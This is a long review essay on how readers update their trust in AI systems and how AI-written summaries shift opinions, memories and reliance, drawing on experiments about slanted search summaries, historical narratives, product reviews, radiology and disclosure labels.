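Beliefs about an AI can also change with experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for three tasks of ten questions each. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about images. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

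The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which in this case gives:

new belief = (strength × first belief + correct answers) / (strength + answers seen)

Strength measures how firmly someone holds their first belief, expressed as a number of imaginary answers. A participant who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, with a strength of 10, believes this as firmly as if they had already seen 7 right answers out of 10. If the AI gets its first answer wrong, the belief should fall to 7/11, or about 64%. To estimate strength, the researchers asked each participant in advance what they would believe after one correct or one wrong answer.

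On average, participants changed their estimates about half as much (0.52 times) as the rule requires given their own predictions. In the example, the participant's estimate would fall from 70% to about 67% instead of 64%.

Even an ideal learner's estimate can be far off after ten answers. If the same participant saw the AI get three of ten grammar questions right, their estimate of its accuracy should fall only to (7 + 3)/20 = 50%, well above the true 30%. Someone who learns half as fast would be further off.

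Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, on average. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. Some carry-over seems reasonable to us when the same system does both tasks, but it can mislead, since an AI that corrects grammar well may still distort the articles it summarises.

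### Slow learning or unchanged answers

An average of one half could mean that people move halfway each time, or that they usually don't move and occasionally move the whole way. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data to distinguish between these patterns. Participants left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of cases. The estimates that did change moved about 0.95 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 0.49 for all the estimates in this analysis.

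Leaving out the unchanged estimates removes the cases where people reacted least and makes the remaining reactions look stronger, so this result doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. An unchanged estimate also doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, because a participant whose belief falls from 70% to 68% might not bother to move the slider. The researchers therefore describe a pattern in what participants reported, without claiming to know what participants privately believed.

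People were more likely to change their estimate when the result surprised them. But some participants never changed an estimate in all 30 trials, even though the feedback they received differed from their beliefs by about as much as it did for everyone else. Their estimates stayed an average of 29.5 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy, while other participants reduced their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1.

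Readers of summaries get much less feedback than the participants in this experiment, who saw the right answer every time. Someone who reads a summary instead of the source usually never finds out what it got wrong. According to Pew Research Center, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true. Many of CNTI's interviewees said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot, but few could describe an example, and the experience didn't stop them from using chatbots. They mostly checked an answer when the stakes were high or it contradicted what they already thought. Because they check answers they disagree with, they are more likely to discover errors that go against their views than errors that support them.

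Readers who learn whether each of an AI's verdicts was correct may still not notice its slant. In the earlier example, the AI that praised 90% of good cameras and 60% of bad ones was right 65% of the time overall. A shopper who counted its correct and incorrect verdicts would eventually learn this figure. But if they trusted every verdict at 65%, they would rely too much on praise, which was right 60% of the time, and too little on criticism, which was right 80% of the time. To discover the slant, they would have to count praise and criticism separately.

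## How far slanted summaries move readers

Readers who never work out which way an AI leans may still come to little harm if its summaries have little influence on them. Researchers measure that influence by giving randomly assigned groups different summaries of the same material and comparing what people believe afterwards. It is harder to show that people changed their beliefs too much, because the researchers often slanted the summaries themselves and many of the questions had no correct answer.

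### One-sided summaries on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned to a topic saw the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About a fifth of participants saw only these results, while the rest also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to summarise the twelve results but to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

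The table shows how people who saw a summary differed from those who didn't, on six-point scales. Positive numbers mean a more favourable view of the product or practice.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| Views on policy | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.34 |

The shifts in attitude are about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person who saw a summary of benefits had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. The paper's conclusion that summaries also moved intentions and policy views comes from testing both kinds of summary together. When the two kinds were tested separately, only the summaries of harms had a clear effect on intentions or policy views. The difference between the two kinds could be due to chance, so this doesn't prove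 that harms persuade people more than benefits do.

The summaries contained no information that wasn't in the twelve results, so someone who had read every result should have given the summary no extra weight. This gives the experiment something close to a benchmark, even though nobody can say what the correct attitude to artificial sweeteners is. On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of benefits ended up 0.77 points more favourable than people who saw a summary of harms, although both groups had the same twelve results in front of them.

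Participants probably didn't read all of that evidence, since half of them finished the whole study, including the questionnaire, in under five minutes. The summary contained new information for anyone who skimmed the results, and nobody had told participants that it was one-sided. They could have noticed, because a third of the results on the page pointed the other way. The shift was larger than the summaries justified, so it counts as overreliance, but we can't tell how much of it a careful reader with five minutes would have avoided.

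The averages also include people who ignored the summary. Participants rated the summary's usefulness only if they had noticed it and said they had read it, and about 1,200 of the 1,608 people shown one rated it. If the summary had no effect on the rest, the shift among those who read it was about a third larger than the table shows.

Summaries of benefits had a larger effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic, but familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of summaries of harms. General trust in AI made a difference more often, with more trusting people responding more strongly in four of the six combinations in the table. Those who trusted AI least showed no clear change in attitude after a summary of benefits. However, participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, which may have influenced their ratings.

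### Accurate summaries with different framing

The AI in that experiment was told to slant its summaries. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested the slant an AI shows by default. The 1,912 American participants read about a 1919 strike by 65,000 Seattle workers that lasted several days, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

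One group read summaries from Wikipedia. A second read default summaries that GPT-4o wrote in the role of a historian and teacher. For the other two groups, the researchers used survey data to give GPT-4o a set of liberal or conservative opinions before it wrote their summaries. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

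| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The default summaries moved people about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, even though nobody had asked for a slant. GPT-4o also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

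The default summaries were compared with Wikipedia, which has its own framing. If Wikipedia's accounts leaned slightly conservative, a neutral summary would also have moved readers in a liberal direction. And because there is no correct opinion about strikes, the result for the default summaries shows that they influenced readers but can't show that readers relied on them too much.

The researchers randomly assigned readers to the two deliberate framings, so both groups would on average have reached the same opinion from a full and balanced account. The groups ended up 0.31 points apart, so at least one framing must have moved its readers away from that opinion, though we can't tell which.

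The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points). The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points, and a further analysis gave strong evidence that they had no effect on liberals. Conservatives didn't discount the liberal summaries, as they would have if people generally discounted a slant they dislike. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leanings. If so, the conservative summaries may have been less persuasive. The default summaries had no clear effect within any of the three groups, perhaps because an effect of 0.10 is hard to detect in a third of the sample.

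### Whether the summary comes first

Search engines and shops usually put the AI summary above the material it summarises. This placement could increase the summary's influence through anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information people receive.

In their experiment on Amazon's summaries, Wang and colleagues showed some participants the summary before four customer reviews and others the summary after them. The table shows how far attitudes to a product moved toward the summary, on a five-point scale, for someone with an average earlier rating. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

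| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Summary after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Reading the summary first roughly doubled its effect. The reviews, by contrast, had about the same effect whether they came first or second.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but a sensible reader might behave the same way. A summary adds little for someone who has already read the reviews, but someone who has read only the summary can still learn a lot from the reviews, such as who had the faulty shutter and how long it took to fail. The clearest sign of anchoring would be a difference in final ratings between the two reading orders, because by then everyone has read the same things. The paper's test instead combines the shifts that followed each source.

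The large effect of negative summaries also has more than one possible explanation. Participants had first seen the seller's description, which presumably gave many of them a good opinion of the product. On a five-point scale, a positive summary can raise a rating of 4 by only one point, while a negative one can lower it by three. Shoppers may also expect a shop's summary to lean towards praise, in which case criticism deserves more weight, as it did with the slanted AI that rated cameras.

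When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided with the reviews. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." About 78% changed their attitude after reading conflicting reviews, compared with 54% after reading a conflicting summary, and the reviews moved attitudes about 0.7 points further.

This may have been a mistake in the opposite direction. The participants saw only four reviews, all positive or all negative, whereas an Amazon summary normally draws on far more. A shopper who finds four complaints below a favourable summary of two thousand reviews should probably trust the summary more. But the experiment used rewritten summaries and hand-picked reviews, so neither was a fair guide to the product, and the results can't show whether the participants were mistaken.

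Xu and colleagues found a weaker effect of position on the search pages. A summary of harms lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points when it was at the top instead of in the middle. The difference for summaries of benefits was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance, and position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. People may also be more likely to read whatever is at the top of a page, which would make a summary there more influential even if nobody gave extra weight to what they read first.

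### Influence that readers don't notice

In the Amazon experiment, the summary influenced people more often than would be expected from their helpfulness rankings. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance and distinguish it from ordinary overreliance. Someone who trusts an AI too much can learn to trust it less, but these participants already thought little of the summaries.

The order of reading may explain part of the gap. Suppose a shopper reads a negative summary, lowers a camera's rating from 4 to 2, and keeps it there after reading four reviews that make the same complaints. The whole change counts as the summary's effect, although the reviews alone might have lowered the rating just as far. If the shopper then ranks the reviews as more helpful because they gave reasons and examples, that ranking counts as a failure to notice the summary's influence.

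Participants had some awareness of what had moved them. Their rankings of the two sources agreed with the sources' measured influence in about two-thirds of cases. The correlation between how highly they ranked a source and how far it had moved them was modest, at 0.22 to 0.25, and about the same for summaries as for reviews.

Researchers could better test whether people notice a summary's influence by asking them how far they think it changed their view, then comparing their answers with the difference in views between randomly assigned groups who did and didn't see it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues did this, so the evidence that people are unaware of a summary's influence is weaker than the evidence that the influence exists.

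People also seem to feel well informed after very little reading. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had all the information they needed to decide, and 89% said they did when the summary and the reviews agreed, compared with 81% when the two contradicted each other.

### Changes in what people remember

A summary can also affect people who have seen the source for themselves. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in eyewitnesses for decades. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe the misinformation effect in *The history of an idea*. People who receive misleading information after an event often report it as their own memory.

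In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno adapted a well-known 1978 experiment to test whether AI summaries have this effect. Participants watched a 25-second animation, made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a red car turns at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign and hits a pedestrian.

Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* describes a study in which participants read a summary written with ChatGPT 24 to 48 hours after watching a video. Some summaries named the correct sign from the video, while in others the researchers had replaced it with the wrong one. Participants then had to say which sign they remembered from the video, ignoring the summary. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading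 one.

About 45% of participants got the sign right even after reading the wrong one, and about 16% got it wrong even after reading the right one. We can therefore estimate that the answer depended on the summary for the remaining 39%, assuming that nobody deliberately answered the opposite of what they read. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* states that more than half of the misled participants formed a false memory. That overstates the effect, because some of them would have chosen the wrong sign anyway.

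Accounts of the experiment mention no group that read a summary with no sign in it, so we can't divide the 39% into people the misleading version harmed and people the accurate version helped. If 65% would have answered correctly without a reminder, the accurate summary raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points and the misleading one lowered it by about 20.

The answers also don't show what happened in people's minds. Some participants may have remembered the right sign until the summary replaced that memory. Others may never have noticed the sign and relied on the summary, their only source. Still others may have remembered one sign, read about another, and decided the summary was more likely to be right. Headlines about AI rewriting memories are accurate only if the first explanation is correct.

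Unlike the experiments on opinions, this one had a correct answer, and the summary led many people to get it wrong. That isn't necessarily overreliance. If someone's day-old memory of a road sign is right 65% of the time, they should prefer a summary that is right more often than that, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had changed the sign in about half of the summaries. Participants were told to ignore the summary, so their answers were still mistakes, but they may have confused their memory of the summary with their memory of the original sign rather than trusted the AI too much.

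The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read about the wrong sign, 46.3% answered correctly with the AI label and 43.4% with the human one, according to TecnoAndroid, and people's trust in AI was unrelated to their accuracy. These results fit this interpretation, because distrusting AI wouldn't help people who no longer remember that a detail came from it. But with about 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

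The procedure probably made the effect stronger than it would be in everyday life. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, participants read the summary one sentence per page and had to wait at least a second before moving on, so they couldn't skim past the sign. The delay of a day or more also gives later information more influence over a memory.

Other experiments on memory have had mixed results. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes one in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. A chatbot that worked misinformation into a conversation had the strongest effect. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues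 (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. The same team states in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that errors in the report distorted people's memory and perception of the incident.

### Summaries of a collision without the collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno also examined the summaries that AI systems produce without tampering. They had ChatGPT and Gemini each summarize both videos five times, for 20 summaries in all. They asked for a neutral, factual account of at least 300 words that included everything important.

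Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026). TecnoAndroid adds that 18 summaries didn't mention the pedestrian getting up afterwards, and that a few stated that there was no pedestrian.

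The two systems omitted similar amounts but made different mistakes. Centrum.cz reports that all of Gemini's summaries contained a serious inaccuracy, compared with 30% of ChatGPT's. Gemini often confused the direction of a turn or the order of events. ChatGPT invented things, such as dangerous manoeuvres or other vehicles, in 70% of its summaries, compared with 50% of Gemini's.

The summaries left out the collision consistently enough to count as producer bias, at least for this scene, because the omission made the event seem harmless almost every time. But the two videos were nearly identical, so the figure of 19 out of 20 reflects how two systems handled one animated accident, not how often AI summaries leave out the main event in general.

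The memory experiment didn't test this kind of error. The one wrong detail in the text participants read was a road sign, which is much easier to forget than a person being hit by a car. People who had watched the video would probably notice if a summary left out the collision. Someone who had only the summary, such as a supervisor reading a report based on a police officer's body camera footage, would have no reason to suspect a collision.

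### Questions with answers in the source

The clearest evidence of overreliance comes from tasks in which people can look up the right answer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller and Pierri (2026) had about 900 people complete more than 8,000 tasks that involved finding information in videos. Some participants had only the videos, some also had an AI assistant, and some had an assistant designed to give false answers.

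The ordinary assistant raised accuracy by 3 to 7% among people who watched the relevant part of the video, and by 27 to 35% among those who didn't. The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by up to 32%. The people it misled could have found the right answers in the videos, so at least some of these errors were avoidable.

Skipping the video was sometimes reasonable, though. The ordinary assistant also cut the time needed by about 10% for short videos and 25% for longer ones, and people who trusted it without watching usually did better as a result. People who didn't check could gain about as much as they could lose, so trusting an unfamiliar assistant would help on average if honest assistants were much more common than deceptive ones.

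An assistant built to give false answers also differs from a slanted summary. A few checks against the video would expose the assistant, but checking each statement in a summary doesn't reveal what was left out.

### How often people open the source

Most of these experiments showed participants the source, or part of it, whereas ordinary readers have to decide to open it. Pew Research Center's *Do people click on links in Google AI summaries?* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits.

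Some of this difference may arise because Google is more likely to show a summary when someone asks a question, and a question with a short answer may not require further reading. People who click on nothing may also have read the snippets below the summary, as the participants on the mock search pages could.

A randomised experiment avoids the first of these problems. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* describes one that tested two kinds of AI summary on a video-sharing site. Informative summaries reduced views of both the science videos and the humanities and history videos, because people used the summary instead of the video. Summaries meant to arouse curiosity increased engagement with the humanities and history videos but reduced engagement with the science videos, where they got in the way of people looking for information.

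In the Amazon experiment, reviews that contradicted the summary changed most people's minds, even when the summary came first. But few shoppers will read those reviews if they click as rarely as Google's users do. Those who read only the summary never see a conflict that would make them doubt it, so laboratory experiments that show everyone both texts may underestimate how much of a summary's slant remains in readers' final opinions.

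## When readers dismiss sound summaries

Readers who ignore AI summaries avoid their slant but also lose whatever is accurate in them. This loss is easy to miss, because readers who dismiss a good summary rarely find out what they could have learned from it.

### Learning facts from a slanted summary

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured how much people remember after reading a summary. In the first of two experiments, 193 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle strike in either a GPT-4o summary or a text adapted from a blog post by University of Washington experts, then answered factual questions. Readers of the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher, so the average one did better than about 68% of those who read the experts' text.

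The second experiment appears to be the one in which Shu and colleagues also measured opinions, since both had 1,912 participants, the same two events and the same four kinds of summary. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries remembered more than readers of Wikipedia, again by 0.48 standard deviations. Readers of the deliberately liberal and conservative summaries also remembered more than Wikipedia readers. Half of the participants knew whether a person or an AI had written the text, but this made no clear difference to their scores. People benefited at every level of income, education and digital literacy.

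The AI summaries' advantage probably came from the writing, since they tended to have shorter sentences and were easier to read. The results don't show that AI summaries usually contain more facts, because the researchers made sure that every text contained the answers and, in the first experiment, gave GPT-4o the questions and answers in advance. Participants also answered straight after reading, so we don't know how long the advantage lasts.

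The default summaries that taught people more than Wikipedia did also moved their opinions slightly in a liberal direction. Readers who accept the whole text absorb the slant along with the facts, and they lose the facts if they reject it all to avoid the slant. Ideally, a reader would remember that about 65,000 workers went on strike and treat the summary's framing of the strike as one view among several. But a reader who checks the facts and finds them correct may conclude that the framing is fair too.

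A memory test also doesn't measure whether readers believe what they remember. A suspicious reader might recall the number of strikers correctly and still doubt it.

### Doubting right and wrong answers alike

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time by design. Participants could ask the chatbot for more, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

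After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about 79% lower if it was right and 85% lower if it was wrong. Agreement therefore fell almost as much for correct answers as for incorrect ones, and participants' overall accuracy fell slightly. Rejecting an answer was risky because each question had four options. Participants who rejected a right answer were always wrong, and those who rejected a wrong answer still had to choose from three options, two of which were wrong.

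Doubt may not have caused all of these rejections. Because participants rated the difficulty after answering, some may have found a web page that contradicted the chatbot and only then decided the question was too hard for it.

One standard deviation more trust in chatbots raised the odds of a correct final answer by about 70% when the chatbot was right and lowered them by about 30% when it was wrong. Across all questions, trust made no clear difference to accuracy.

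A friendlier chatbot, which used emojis and praised the question, also made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. The researchers emphasise this result, but the estimated increase in agreement with right answers was nearly as large and only narrowly missed statistical significance. Friendliness seems to have made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong.

Participants who were more familiar with AI terms came closer to distinguishing when the chatbot was right from when it was wrong. They were more accurate than less familiar participants when it was wrong and not clearly less accurate when it was right, although their overall advantage could be due to chance.

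Participants tended to check either all of the chatbot's answers or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. In their comments, 31 people said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them by default.

Yazan and colleagues see underreliance in people who check every answer and always prefer web results to the chatbot. But checking everything is sensible when a chatbot is wrong half the time. It didn't help much in this study, as people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, possibly because the researchers chose wrong answers that often appear in search results. For example, many pages name Asian elephants as the first animals to pass the mirror test, although bottlenose dolphins passed it earlier.

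People who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate. But they weren't more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more, so something else about them may explain the difference.

Some people are less reluctant to follow an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AI answers. This deference mostly helped. The teams answered 81.7% of the questions correctly, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone.

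### How radiologists weigh an AI's opinion

Experts can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely certain conditions were. These estimates weren't summaries, but the radiologists similarly had to combine the AI's output with their own judgment. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

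The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates brought the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to them, yet didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log odds of final estimate = 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log odds of own estimate

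An ideal radiologist would give their own evidence and the AI's a weight of 1 each, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists in the study gave the AI about a quarter of the proper weight, a mistake called automation neglect. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the radiologist and the AI each estimate a 30% chance that a particular patient has it. If their estimates are based on unrelated signs of disease, the right combined estimate is about 62%. If both are based on the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI adds no new evidence and the right estimate is still 30%. With the weights above, the radiologist would estimate about 40% in both cases, relying too little on the AI in the first and too much in the second.

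If radiologists had only underweighted the AI, it would still have helped them, because a partial correction is better than none. But counting the same evidence twice can make an estimate worse, which is consistent with the results. The AI made radiologists more accurate when its estimate confidently indicated that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was near the middle of the scale. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

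Distrust of the AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for its low weight. Only 16% of the radiologists who answered a final survey thought the AI was inaccurate. In a separate experiment on fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people underreacted to an AI more because they overestimated their own judgment than because they underestimated the AI. Telling such people that the AI is reliable would address the smaller part of the problem.

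The balance between these mistakes is probably different for summaries. A shopper who hasn't read any of a camera's reviews has little evidence to count twice, so the greater danger is giving the summary too little weight.

### Labels that reveal an AI author

Many people want to know when an AI has written something, but a label may lead them to dismiss accurate text. In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, Toff and Simon (2024) showed each of 1,483 Americans one of three AI-written news articles, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Only some participants saw a label disclosing that an AI had written the article.

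Participants who saw the label gave the news outlet an average trust rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who didn't. But they considered the article just as accurate and fair. The drop in trust was largest among people who already trusted the news most. The invented outlet was called "Intelligent Press", which may have made some people suspect AI even without a label. If so, the experiment understates the label's effect.

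Some participants also saw a list of links to the articles the AI had used. The label reduced trust mainly when this list was missing. We don't know whether anyone opened the links, so the list may have reassured people simply by being there.

The experiment can't show whether the lower trust was a mistake, because Toff and Simon didn't compare articles of different accuracy. An earlier version of their paper describes a study by Longoni and colleagues that included both true and false headlines. People were more likely to disbelieve headlines they knew were by an AI than headlines by humans, whether the headlines were true or false.

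In *Man vs. Machine*, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) varied both the real author and the stated one. They recruited 366 people in eleven countries, mostly through the mailing lists of a food policy research institute. Each participant read a blog post, written by either researchers or ChatGPT, about a research paper. A note above the post stated either that researchers had written it or that they had generated it with AI, then reviewed and edited it. The note was false for about half of the participants.

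The results in the table are approximate and were calculated from the paper's statistical model. The first figure is the average quality rating on a scale of 0 to 4, and the second is the share of readers who rated the post's overall quality as high or very high.

| Real author | Note names only researchers | Note discloses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2.97 (70%) | 2.91 (60%) |
| ChatGPT | 2.77 (54%) | 2.91 (65%) |

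Readers rated ChatGPT's posts lower than the researchers' posts when the note named only researchers, but not when it disclosed AI use. Disclosing AI use was associated with higher ratings for ChatGPT's posts but lower ratings for the researchers' posts. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant for the share of high ratings but not for the average rating. The paper doesn't separately test whether disclosure improved the ratings of ChatGPT's posts.

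The paper calls the AI posts objectively better only because they were easier to read, requiring about 14.6 years of schooling by a standard formula, compared with 16.9 for the researchers' posts. About 80% of the participants had at least a master's degree and may have wanted more detail. Participants gave the AI posts lower marks for length, detail and even ease of understanding. Some of these low ratings may therefore have been fair assessments of the text.

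Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers penalised uncertainty about who had written the post, and that disclosure removed it. But the comparison group was explicitly told that researchers had written the post. Perhaps ChatGPT's style made some of them doubt that. It also seems unlikely that readers simply held AI to a lower standard, because the researchers' own posts didn't receive higher ratings when the note credited AI.

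If disclosure did help ChatGPT's posts, this may be partly because the note promised human review. It said the researchers took full responsibility for the content, whereas the label in the news experiment described how an AI had generated the article. Neither the real nor the stated author clearly affected whether readers planned to share the post or use it in their decisions.

In these experiments, labels affected how people rated a publisher or a text, but had no clear effect on what they remembered from the text or planned to do with it. A lower rating is therefore weak evidence that readers will ignore a text's content.

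### How one reader can make both mistakes

Someone who becomes more suspicious of every summary will reject more distorted ones, but also more sound ones. Suppose a shopper reads 80 sound summaries and 20 distorted ones and can't tell them apart. If the shopper accepts 90% of each kind, they reject 8 sound summaries and accept 18 distorted ones, for a total of 26 mistakes. If a news story about AI errors then leads them to accept only 50% of each kind, they reject 40 sound summaries and accept 10 distorted ones, for a total of 50 mistakes. The shopper now rejects 8 more distorted summaries than before, but also 32 more sound ones.

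The extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if accepting a distorted summary did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Even then, the shopper would do better to ignore all the summaries.

Experimenters often make the AI wrong half of the time, as Yazan and colleagues did, and this makes suspicion look less harmful than it usually is. If 50 of the 100 summaries were distorted, the same loss of trust would lead readers to reject 20 more distorted summaries and 20 more sound ones, so the total number of mistakes would stay the same.

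The ability to tell distorted summaries from sound ones has a much greater effect. A shopper who rejects half of the 20 distorted summaries but only a tenth of the 80 sound ones makes 18 mistakes. This shopper catches as many distorted summaries as the suspicious shopper but rejects 32 fewer sound ones.

Readers can also make both mistakes with a single summary. A shopper who likes a brand may accept exaggerated praise for its camera and dismiss an accurate complaint about the shutter. Believing that the AI is biased doesn't necessarily help. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their warnings made people discount arguments for the expert consensus. A low opinion of AI summaries doesn't reliably protect readers either. In the Amazon experiment, the summaries often influenced people who didn't find them very helpful. Such a reader could reject the complaint about the shutter because an AI wrote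 it and still adopt the summary's favourable view of the camera.

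## Warnings, sources and other aids for the reader

Suppose 70 of 100 summaries are sound and 30 are distorted, and a reader accepts 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the distorted ones. The table compares a warning that lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points with an aid that lowers only the rate for distorted summaries.

| | Sound summaries accepted | Distorted summaries rejected | Correct judgments |
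|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75 |
| Warning that lowers both rates | 49 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 67 |
| Aid that lowers only the second rate | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 81 |

The warning and the aid catch the same number of distorted summaries, but the warning also makes the reader reject 14 more sound ones.

The total can mislead on its own. If a reassuring design raised both acceptance rates by 5 points, the total would rise to 77, even though the reader would accept more distorted summaries. We therefore need to know how an aid changes each rate.

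### General warnings

A notice that appears above every summary gives readers no reason to treat one summary differently from another. At best, it might prompt them to look more closely. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general caution about bias had no detectable effect.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a similar result among 669 people who compared their own writing on political topics with an AI's version. Some saw a general disclaimer about accuracy, and others saw a specific one, such as a warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Without a disclaimer, 57.8% preferred the AI's version to their own and 23.1% edited it. None of the disclaimers reliably changed either figure.

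These writers knew their own opinions, so they could spot a distortion more easily than someone who hasn't seen the source of a summary. But they may have noticed the distortion and accepted it because the AI wrote more clearly.

### Disclosing the direction of the slant

To correct for a slant, readers need to know its strength as well as its direction. Research on human advisers suggests that people tend to underestimate the strength.

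Cain, Loewenstein and Moore concluded in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and gave their own estimate.

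Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, while others earned more when the estimate was too high. Some estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a note in large type explaining how the adviser was paid. The jars contained $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
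| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by another $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimates grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could be due to chance. The estimates in the last column look accurate on average only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual estimates were further from the truth than in the other groups.

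Cain and colleagues repeated the experiment with house prices, which people could judge better. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, but advisers again exaggerated more. Estimators still earned less with disclosure than without it, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

Part of this problem doesn't apply to AI summaries. Human advisers may exaggerate when they disclose a bias, either because they expect people to discount their advice or because disclosure eases their conscience. Adding a notice above an AI summary doesn't make the summary more flattering unless the company also changes the AI.

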